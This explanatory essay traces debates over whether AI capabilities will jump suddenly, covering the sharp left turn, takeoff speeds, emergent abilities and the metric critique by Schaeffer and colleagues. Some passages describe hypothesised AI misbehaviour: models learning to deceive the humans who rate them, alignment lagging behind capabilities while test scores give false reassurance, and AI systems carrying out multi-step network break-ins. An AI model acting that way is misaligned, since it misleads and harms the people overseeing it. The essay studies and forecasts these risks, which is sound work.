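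Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit to one algorithm. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also from the supplement, they guess that GPT-5 reasoned less generally than a human child, despite having absorbed far more textbooks. They say that closing that gap might take a little more scale, one brilliant idea or four more breakthroughs, and that nobody knows which.

### What evolution was selecting for

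So far the argument has assumed that human abilities jumped. AI Impacts questions this because evolution did not select for the things humans are best at. It selected for animals that could prosper physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard it is unclear that humans were much further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of other animals. A process that had always selected for the ability to build spacecraft could probably have produced a humanlike but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

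Christiano makes a similar point in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so their products should pass through intermediate levels of ability that evolution did not select for. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects a change in what evolution selected for, and is weak evidence of how ability grows when developers select for usefulness throughout.

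This objection is a good reason not to assume that AI progress will follow the pattern of human history. It does not fully answer Soares, who is concerned about abilities that nobody trained for. Developers train models to predict text and to solve problems with checkable answers. An ability that this training rewards only indirectly could still appear late and then grow quickly, as science did in humans. The objection is stronger for dangerous skills that developers train for more directly.

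AI Impacts also objects to the comparison of brain sizes on separate grounds. If extra hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers would have bought a lot of it early on, and no cheap leap would remain by the time AI approached human level. Developers have roughly done this. According to the supplement, parameter counts grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion for GPT-2 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

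Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains. GPT-3, released in 2020, was 117 times the size of GPT-2, which is equivalent to nearly four successive enlargements of three and a half times each. If each of those enlargements had added as much capability as separates humans from chimpanzees, GPT-3 would have been far more capable than it was. The comparison is therefore at best evidence that a threshold exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they cannot say where it is.

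### Culture as the cause

Humans may also owe their success to what they can do in groups. AI Impacts raises this possibility, and Pope (2023) bases a different explanation of the human jump on it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

In most species, animals learn a great deal but pass only their genes to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of their learning through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates every second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope therefore thinks that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly, and that progress sped up sharply when culture let people pass on what they had learned.

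AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model. In evolution, what an animal learned over billions of steps was lost, and only a slight adjustment to the design was kept. Each new AI model usually starts from scratch too, but it uses far more computing power than its predecessor. If every model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together would have used a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would save only about 11 percent. AI development therefore has no enormous store of discarded learning that a new process could start using.

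Pope concludes that we know what caused the jump in human capabilities, that this cause is absent from AI development, and that forecasts about AI should therefore give evolution no weight. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the explosions.

Pope is right that the size of the human jump is a poor guide to what AI will do, but the rest of his conclusion is too strong. Chimpanzees also pass on some learned behaviour, such as tool use, though it does not build up into science. Something about individual human brains presumably allowed culture to accumulate, and that could itself have been a threshold. Pope's rule would also exclude most historical comparisons, because few causes carry over exactly from one case to another.

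In his follow-up post, Soares had already given culture a large role in his account, so he and Pope agree on much of what happened to humans. They disagree about whether anything could do for AI what culture did for humans. Pope suggests that AI could contribute to AI research or seek out its own training data, for example by running very fast cycles of biological experiments. He thinks either might cause a fast takeoff, but he expects a smaller relative jump than culture produced in humans, and one that researchers could study beforehand in current systems. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working through it. He disputes the argument from human evolution for sudden gains, but not the argument from AI research.

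In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a bad model of AI training, but thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture work. Knowledge grows when people come up with ideas, share them, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope dealt with the sharing, which language models already do well. Byrnes thinks the bigger change will come when AI can select and build on ideas by itself, in any field and without limit.

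His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also improve without new data, but only because the rules of chess determined who had won each game. Mathematicians can often tell whether an idea is coherent before anyone has checked it, and people use the same kind of judgement in economics, law and military strategy, where they have no perfect way to check their answers.

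Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs animals and returns after 5,000 generations to see how they are doing. Humans surprise her most, because they keep inventing things that change their own circumstances. Byrnes thinks another 100,000 years would surprise her even more. If so, the human takeoff is still going on, and Pope cannot treat it as a single release of learning that had previously gone to waste.

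In 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet have this combination to any significant degree, but warned that his assessment might already be out of date. AI has since proved famous mathematical conjectures, an impressive feat of discovery. But software can check mathematical arguments step by step, so these results don't show how well AI can judge its own ideas in fields without such a check.

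Byrnes is less committed to an abrupt change than the title of his review might suggest. He says the change could come in a single training run with a better learning method, but he thinks a more gradual change is more likely. He mentions a transition of perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste that time.

### The 2025 book

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" when asked whether AI will cross critical thresholds and take off. They add that this matters little to their main thesis, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The thesis requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, however long that takes. Thresholds are a reason to act early, because someone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at everything may have very little time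 left.

Their thesis also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* describes two siblings, one better at composing music and the other at writing novels, and it would be hard to say which was smarter. But if one were better at two thousand things and the other at one, nobody would call them equals. AI could overtake humans in this way one skill at a time, without ever acquiring a general ability all at once.

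They also accept that training an AI is very different from natural selection. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* contrasts current AI systems, which imitate human writing and solve artificial problems, with human ancestors, who had to cooperate and compete in bands of hunter-gatherers. They use this difference to explain why AI is unlikely to acquire love and friendship as humans did. It should also make them cautious about the timing of any jump, and the supplement offers the human case only as a sign that thresholds exist, without making a forecast from it.

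Gradual progress would nevertheless matter more to Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis than they allow. Some people hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to kill everyone is a different kind of test subject from one that could. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says they do not make clear why the difference between the two should be so sharp, and suggests that they may be assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

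They can defend part of their answer without assuming a jump in ability. A steadily improving AI must at some point become able to kill everyone, and nobody can safely test what it does with that power. But if the AI just past that point is only slightly more capable than the AI just before it, methods that worked on the earlier AI are more likely to work on the later one. Kraus says a step-by-step approach could then remain useful. So the speed of change affects how likely people are to solve the problem, even if it doesn't affect what happens when they fail.

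### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipates the complaint that nobody could refute his view. In a note to the 2022 post, he says in advance that he would not count it as evidence against his view if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expects AI to do better and better on measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, and thinks the scores will give people a false sense of security.

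He also says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the levels and only hopes that he would recognize them. Full superintelligence without a turn would settle the matter, but too late to be useful. He concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, so anyone who is sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He calls this property of his view inconvenient.

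The complaint is therefore logically wrong, since some observations would refute Soares, but it has practical force. AI now writes most of the approved code at one leading company and has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and no sharp left turn has followed. A critic could say that AI has passed several important levels in the way Soares described, and he could reply that none of them was the relevant one. Because he did not name any in 2022, his note cannot settle the disagreement. The prediction would have been much more useful if he had listed specific abilities and the alignment failures he expected to accompany them.

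If smooth gains on present-day tests are weak evidence against a sharp left turn because the systems have not yet reached the dangerous kind of generality, then sharp gains on the same tests are weak evidence for one. Someone who believed in the sharp left turn for Soares's reasons therefore had little reason to change their confidence in it, either when Wei and colleagues published their curves or when Schaeffer and colleagues explained most of them away.

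## How benchmark results came to stand for sudden gains

By June 2022, when Wei and colleagues published their curves, several researchers who worried about AI had already become less confident that it would advance in a sudden jump. They still expected enormous changes, but they had looked for good reasons to expect a jump and found few. Tests of language models then seemed to provide such a reason.

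### Less confidence in a jump, 2018 to 2020

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that progress would be gradual. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a good one. He thought this reasoning had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Either would be far faster than economies grow now, so he was not predicting a calm transition.

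Christiano also considered and rejected the arguments for a jump. One was that scaling up a trained model would introduce a discontinuity. He replied that somebody would train a worse model first. People later based a similar argument on emergent abilities, but in 2018 they had no emergent-ability curves to support it.

On the same day, Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for discontinuity. She did not find any of them "that compelling yet", but said she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability. Both writers asked readers for better arguments.

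Two years later, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic case in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected that the case often assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until a single system acquires roughly all the mental abilities of a person within perhaps a day or a month. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a lot about what such a system might do next, including how it might improve itself, but Garfinkel thought they had often taken its sudden arrival for granted.

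Garfinkel offered "smooth expansion" as an alternative. In this scenario, AI takes over more tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, AI already outperforms people at most things. Safety problems would probably show up in minor forms before they became catastrophic. Garfinkel did not think gradual change guaranteed a good response, and mentioned climate change as a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly. But he thought people were much better off than if they had woken up one day to a different climate.

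Garfinkel also explained why many machine-learning researchers had never embraced the older arguments. The arguments used abstract ideas such as intelligence and goals, and had little to do with the systems researchers were building. He recalled that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which he considered the main route to advanced AI agents.

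*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, also from 2020, compared AI with three older technologies. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved step by step. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs to be in place at once. AI is too valuable for people to neglect, so a jump would need a cause like the one behind nuclear weapons, and the essay found no clear one. The essay argued that the answer mattered for safety because a plan in which weaker AIs supervise slightly stronger ones might work during fast but continuous progress, but would probably fail across a large jump.

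Not everyone changed their mind. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the matter after Yudkowsky wrote a running response to "Takeoff speeds". Even Christiano was only relatively gradualist and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Steinhardt's argument from emergence

Emergent abilities matter to the claim that a worse version comes first. If a model slightly smaller than the best one is far less capable, the earlier version may provide little warning of what the next one will do.

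Eight months before the emergence study appeared, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that emergence could make AI suddenly dangerous. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he described emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a quantitative change, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. His examples included GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. He expected some future abilities to appear just as suddenly, and thought one such as hacking could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning, since training on human ratings can reward a model for misleading the people who rate it.

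Steinhardt included the premise about time that Ng's later argument lacked. From past examples, he estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from first signs to widespread presence, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. Even five years could therefore be too short, so his argument does not require an ability to appear overnight. However, the estimate comes from only a few cases, and developers could shorten or lengthen the time by scaling up their models faster or slower.

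In January 2022 he began a series of posts called *More Is Different for AI*, after a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In one of them, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for a sharp one. Uranium reaching critical mass is a phase transition, while specialisation is more gradual. Many later readers nevertheless took every emergent ability to be sudden.

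Steinhardt's examples of emergence in AI were of both kinds:

- **Cheap storage.** A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, which helped make it practical to learn from large amounts of data.
- **Deep learning.** More computing power and data allowed large neural networks to overtake simpler methods that had worked better at small scales.
- **Learning from a prompt.** GPT-3's score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate from a few examples.
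- **"Grokking".** Small networks learned the training examples in certain logic and mathematics problems perfectly within 1,000 steps, yet failed on new examples until about step 100,000. By a million steps they were getting nearly all of those right too.

Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends in AI would break more and more often. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for this, especially as recent events are easier to remember. He acknowledged both problems in a footnote, but offered to bet that more phase transitions would follow. Unlike the last two cases, the first two were changes in a whole field over many years, so they give little reason to expect an ability to appear within months.

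Steinhardt also used emergence to argue for a different way of predicting the future of AI. He thought that most machine-learning researchers relied about 95 percent on data and 5 percent on philosophical reasoning, and he recommended something closer to an even split. If trends were going to break, extrapolating them would not be enough, and researchers should also consider thought experiments, the kind of argument that Garfinkel had seen them dismiss. Emergence, which appeared in their own data, gave them a reason to reconsider.

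### Smooth on average, abrupt in particular

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed that a model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as the model gets larger, while its performance on a particular task can change abruptly. They compared this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is such a small part of what a model does that a large change in performance on it can have almost no effect on the overall error.

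They gave three examples:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Questions from 57 subjects (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gets 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

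Some of these jumps are more abrupt than others. In the programming example, a model twice the size solved about twice as many problems and still failed at most of them. The jump in addition scores is much more impressive, but the largest GPT-3 model is more than 13 times the size of the second largest. Christiano's argument depends on how a model just below the largest size would have scored, which the results do not show. If a model with 150 billion parameters would have got 75 percent of the sums right, it would have been only slightly worse than the largest model.

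Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless abilities for these examples, but warned that harmful ones might also appear in large models and be hard to anticipate. To explore this, they had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. They chose this task because its potential for harm was obvious, and did not think anyone should use a language model for it.

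They also described surprises that did not involve a sudden jump in ability. The game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject. A smoother way of scoring tests would not have prevented this surprise, because the game had this ability when it came out and nobody could know that until someone tried it.

Anthropic later summarised the research in a short memo, writing that developers cannot tell people precisely what new behaviours will emerge as they scale up their models. This claim is about what developers know, not about how much time will pass between a safe model and a dangerous one.

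### What the emergence study added

Wei and colleagues turned scattered examples like these into a long list. Besides GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, they reported jumps in several other families of models and on many kinds of task. They also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only models above a certain size. This selection gives an idea of the range:

| Ability or technique | Model | Training operations | Parameters |
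|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

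The last of these, the Word in Context test, is the best example of a surprise. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, with up to about 5 × 10²³ training operations. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was to blame, and suggested training a similarly large model that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using about five times as much training computation as the largest of the earlier models. Experts who had seen the flat results had therefore misjudged what it would take to improve them. The sharpness of the improvement is less clear, because the two PaLM models that the study compares differ almost ninefold in size.

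The list as a whole looks less like one great leap than its individual entries do. Training computation rises by a factor of about 28,000 from the first row of the table to the last. This is only a rough comparison because the rows cover different models and techniques, but the abilities clearly did not all arrive together. Even if each had appeared instantly at its own threshold, AI would have gained them one after another as developers built larger models. That is closer to Garfinkel's smooth expansion than to a brain in a box. The list would support a sudden gain in general ability only if there were reason to think that many important abilities share a threshold, or that one of them unlocks the others.

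Wei and colleagues were also more cautious than many of their readers. They warned that scoring only exact answers could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a smoother measure of error improved even in small models whose scores were flat. They thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice and other classification tests.

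*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* discusses "emergent risks" only briefly. It suggests that risks might appear without anybody explicitly training for them, as abilities had, and cites Steinhardt and Ganguli's group for this. It then reviews research on bias, toxic language and models that memorise their training data. The results were mixed. For example, larger models did better on one test of gender bias, but another test found that bias could increase with size when the context was ambiguous. The only change in this review that the paper calls emergent is an improvement, Gopher's sudden gain on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. The paper lists hidden vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content as risks that might exist only in future models. It gives no evidence that any of these has a threshold, and the discussion doesn't mention AI improving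 itself or how long a takeoff might last.

### How readers made the connection

One early reader was aog, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. In a 2022 post sharing the study, aog recalled having argued against the view that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence and cause a "hard takeoff", an extremely rapid rise in capabilities. The paper did not entirely resolve that debate, aog wrote, but it was "strong evidence that language models often have surprising jumps in capabilities". Someone thanked aog for sharing an "updated view".

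This is a clear case of a sceptic treating emergence as evidence, and it was reasonable because the study gave people a reason to expect more surprises from language models. aog also kept those surprises separate from the larger claim about general intelligence. The post quotes an early version of the study's abstract, the one its first readers saw, which said that emergence "implies" that further scaling could expand what models can do. The final version makes a weaker claim, that emergence "raises the question" of whether it could.

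The phrase reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI reported that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and quoted its warning about a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". In that wording, emergent capabilities are part of what makes the race dangerous, but there is no explanation of how they would lead to harm. Signatories could have had different dangers in mind, from unreliable chatbots to an intelligence explosion.

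A month later, Schaeffer and colleagues cited four works from 2022 for their opening remark that emergent abilities matter for safety: Steinhardt's January post, a piece by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks on detecting emergent behaviour, and two posts about the sharp left turn. Their reference list does not include Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Soares. They were therefore responding to a recent version of the worry, and readers who knew only the paper's introduction could easily have assumed there was no older one.

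Some of the texts present emergence as the source of a worry, some as a justification for one, and some only as an example of how a danger might appear.

| Text | What it takes from emergence | Role of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, October 2021 | Hacking or deception could appear before institutions can respond | Origin of this version of the argument, and its main justification |
| *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, January 2022 | Trends in AI will break more often | Justification |
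| Ganguli and colleagues, February 2022 | Large models may have harmful abilities that small ones lack | Justification |
| Wei and colleagues, June 2022 | Risks might appear in the same way as abilities | Illustration |
| aog, 2022 | Language models often make surprising jumps | Justification for expecting jumps, but not for a hard takeoff |
| The pause letter, March 2023 | The race to build larger models is dangerous | Justification, without a supporting argument in the quoted phrase |
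| Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2023 | Larger models might become dangerous without warning | Justification, with earlier writers cited for it |
| Stanford HAI, May 2023 | A larger model might turn out to be malevolent | Presented as the origin of the fear |

The history goes wrong in the last row. Stanford HAI's article begins with technology leaders promoting emergent abilities, then presents the fear of an unpredictable and malevolent model as the darker side of the same story. A reader who first read about this fear there would naturally conclude that it came from the benchmark results and should disappear with them.

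### A new meaning for "sharp left turn"

This confusion grew worse as people began to use Soares's phrase "sharp left turn" differently. He had meant a future point at which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment, but by late 2022 some AI safety researchers were applying the phrase to sharp rises in test scores. On one view, the BIG-Bench jumps seemed at first to be some of the best evidence for sharp left turns, although the probabilities that models gave to correct answers had improved smoothly. One sceptical reader doubted that this was the concept Soares had been writing about.

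By May 2023 the new meaning had appeared in Stanford HAI's article, which attributed the name to the shape of the graphs. The name suits them because, when model size increases from left to right, a line that turns left starts to climb.

But the new meaning leaves out half of Soares's idea, because a graph of test scores can show an ability improving but not whether the AI's alignment has kept up. The new meaning also changes what would count as a refutation, since a better way of scoring a test can make a bend in the graph disappear. Someone who knew only the new meaning could read the 2023 critique and sincerely believe it had answered Soares.

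### Did the original proponents use emergence as evidence?

There seems to be no clear case of Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Soares basing the argument for sudden gains on emergent abilities in language models. The main texts by Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom predate the research on these abilities, and Soares's 2022 post does not cite it. An example may well exist among their many other writings, interviews and social media posts, but it would show that one of them had welcomed the new evidence, not that the original argument had depended on it.

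*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the nearest example, from Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Yudkowsky said that self-improvement was only one input, and supported this with the recent "impressively fast scaling of Go-playing ability", which had not involved a seed AI.

Yudkowsky used a machine-learning result as evidence that large gains can come quickly, so the older proponents did not rely only on abstract reasoning. But his example was the board game Go, it came five years before the emergence study, and it supported a view he had already defended on other grounds in 2008. Anyone who counts fast progress in Go as evidence for sudden gains should also count slow progress in other fields as evidence against them.

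Steinhardt's argument depended much more on the benchmark results. Emergence was his main reason to expect risky new abilities, and several of his examples came from language models. If those models' apparent jumps came only from the scoring, he would lose part of his case for expecting dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. His point about slow institutions would still hold, because a capability that takes five years to spread can outpace a government that takes ten years to respond.

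## The case that the metric critique should lower confidence

In their metric critique, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most emergent abilities come from how models are scored. They explain how steady improvement can look sudden, then report three sets of tests. They raise AI safety only in the paper's introduction, and the three implications they list in an online summary all concern metrics and scaling. The conclusions about risk came from Schaeffer's remarks to Stanford HAI and from people who read the paper.

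### How all-or-nothing scoring can look like a jump

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Suppose that the right answer to a question is L tokens long and that a model has the same chance, p, of getting each token right, regardless of whether it gets the others right. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^L, so a metric (a rule for scoring answers) that gives credit only for perfect answers will produce a score of about p^L.

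Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. It averages about L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give these results:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
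| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the number of mistakes but adds only ten percentage points to the share of perfect answers. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only one more mistake per answer but adds 24 points. Anyone who counted only perfect answers would think the model had learned the task suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect p with model size using the scaling law introduced earlier, in which the error equals (N/c)^α. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α). Suppose, for illustration, that each of five models is ten times the size of the last and has half its error, starting from an error of 0.5 for the smallest. Their chances of getting one token right are 61, 78, 88, 94 and 97 percent, and their chances of getting ten right are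 0.7, 8, 29, 54 and 73 percent.

In this formula, a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without making it steeper on the usual graph, where each step to the right multiplies model size by ten. At the rate in the example, a model needs to be about 2,000 times larger to do as well on ten tokens as a smaller model does on one. This shift moves the long flat start of the curve from models too small for anyone to bother testing to models that researchers do test.

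Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens are not independent and that p varies from token to token. Mistakes often come in clusters, which makes perfect answers more common than p^L implies. For example, a model that forgets to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect answer would be p, and exact scoring could not create a jump. The formula is therefore an approximation, and only tests can show how well it fits real models.

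It also does not apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single token. There, a jump can come from a cut-off in the scoring. BIG-Bench's Multiple Choice Grade gives a model one point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores zero, but at 0.51 it scores one. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24. A test's score averages over many questions, so it jumps only if many of them cross the cut-off at about the same model size.

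A jump can look sharper still when the test is short or there are few large models to compare. A model that gives perfect answers 0.6 percent of the time has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it will often look completely incapable. The two largest GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023 differed in size by a factor of 26, and a graph that joins them with a straight line cannot show what happens at the sizes in between.

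### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of perfect answers stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose steeply as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size, so the difference must have come from the scoring.

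"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports results on a larger set of arithmetic problems, large enough to measure very low scores. Even the smallest models did better than chance when only exact answers counted. The share of exact answers fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L predicts for an answer of L digits, each correct with probability p.

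Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) illustrates the intuition behind partial credit with the sum of 100 and 278. An answer of 376 is much better than −9.34, but an exact grader fails both. Token edit distance captures this difference only roughly. If each digit is a token, it scores 376 and 978 as equally close to the correct answer, 378, because each has one wrong digit.

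The arithmetic results are good evidence that small models had some ability that exact scoring hid, but they do not show that the improvement was slow. In Ganguli and colleagues' example, GPT-3 went from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit sums. If the three digits of each answer were independent and equally hard, the chance of getting a digit right would have risen from about 43 to about 93 percent. Partial credit turns a tenfold improvement into roughly a doubling, which is much less startling but still a large gain from one model to the next.

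Their second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. They looked for jumps with an emergence score that the benchmark's creators had devised. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next:

emergence score = (highest − lowest) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best one. A model family that scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 percent gets a score of 60 because nearly all of its gain comes in one step, while a family that climbs from 0 to 60 percent in four equal steps gets 4.

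At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. That count relies on a score that only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the 2022 study's lead author, had compiled by hand. The listed abilities appeared under only four metrics. More than 92 percent of them appeared under Multiple Choice Grade or Exact String Match, which requires the model's answer to match the correct one character for character.

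That percentage would mean little if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. A further check avoids this problem. Google's LaMDA models had made sudden gains on several tasks when scored by Multiple Choice Grade. BIG-Bench had published the models' outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore the same tasks with the Brier score, and the sudden gains disappeared.

They also suspected that some jumps were luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and the paper estimates about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. That gives about 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the total at around a million. With so many graphs, a few would probably show a jump by chance.

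In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in computer vision, where researchers had not reported any, by changing the scoring. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the success rate rose sharply at a certain size. They got similar curves from networks that classified handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network got every character in a group right.

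The vision experiments show that a scoring rule can by itself create the appearance of a jump. The GPT-3 and LaMDA results are better evidence of whether this happened in a particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private, so their results do not cover PaLM's unexpected success on the Word in Context test. They caution that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

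### From smooth scores to a warning

The critique could make AI safer by helping people predict dangers that would otherwise surprise them. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, and an AI system has to get all of them right. The same five models as before attempt it, with their errors halving at each tenfold increase in size. A tester who counts only complete break-ins sees success rates of 0.7, 8 and 29 percent in the first three models, so the first looks harmless and the third looks like a breakthrough. If the tester instead counts successful steps, the rates are 61, 78 and 88 percent. The tester can use that pattern to predict, before anyone trains the fourth model, that it will complete a little over half of its attacks.

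The critique is useful even to someone who still expects a sharp rise in the number of successful attacks. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one user compared a hypothetical claim that language models suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ training operations with a claim that they do so at a level nobody can predict. The user found both worrying, but the second much more so. If the critique lets people predict the level, they can prepare defences before a developer trains a model that large.

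To get from the critique to lower confidence in sudden capability gains, a person has to accept roughly the following:

1. As language models grow, their chance of getting each token right rises smoothly.
2. Most of the apparent jumps in ability come from scoring that hides this.
3. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking and deception, will also improve smoothly on some suitable measure.
4. People will choose that measure in advance, know roughly what level is dangerous, and keep testing.
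5. The warning will come early enough for people to act on it.

Scaling laws support the first premise, and Schaeffer and colleagues' tests support the second. The third extends their results to abilities they did not test. The last two are mainly about what people will do and how much time they will have, and no analysis of old test scores could establish them.

Matthew Barnett shared the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on LessWrong on 2 May 2023. He thought it important partly because, if AI abilities are predictable, people can forecast when dangerous ones will arrive, which strengthens the case for building many more benchmarks. He also considered the result some evidence against the idea that "understanding is discontinuous", meaning that important abilities suddenly come together at some level. He took this idea to be one of the main intuitions behind "foom", a nickname for an extremely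 fast takeoff.

Barnett's second point implicitly assumes the third premise, that results about digits and multiple-choice answers also apply to understanding in general. Barnett's phrase "some evidence" is about right. Someone who thinks that understanding arrives all at once should expect at least some of the jumps to remain when the metric changes, so their confidence should fall a little when the jumps disappear. It should not fall far, because a model could improve steadily at arithmetic and still suddenly acquire some more general ability.

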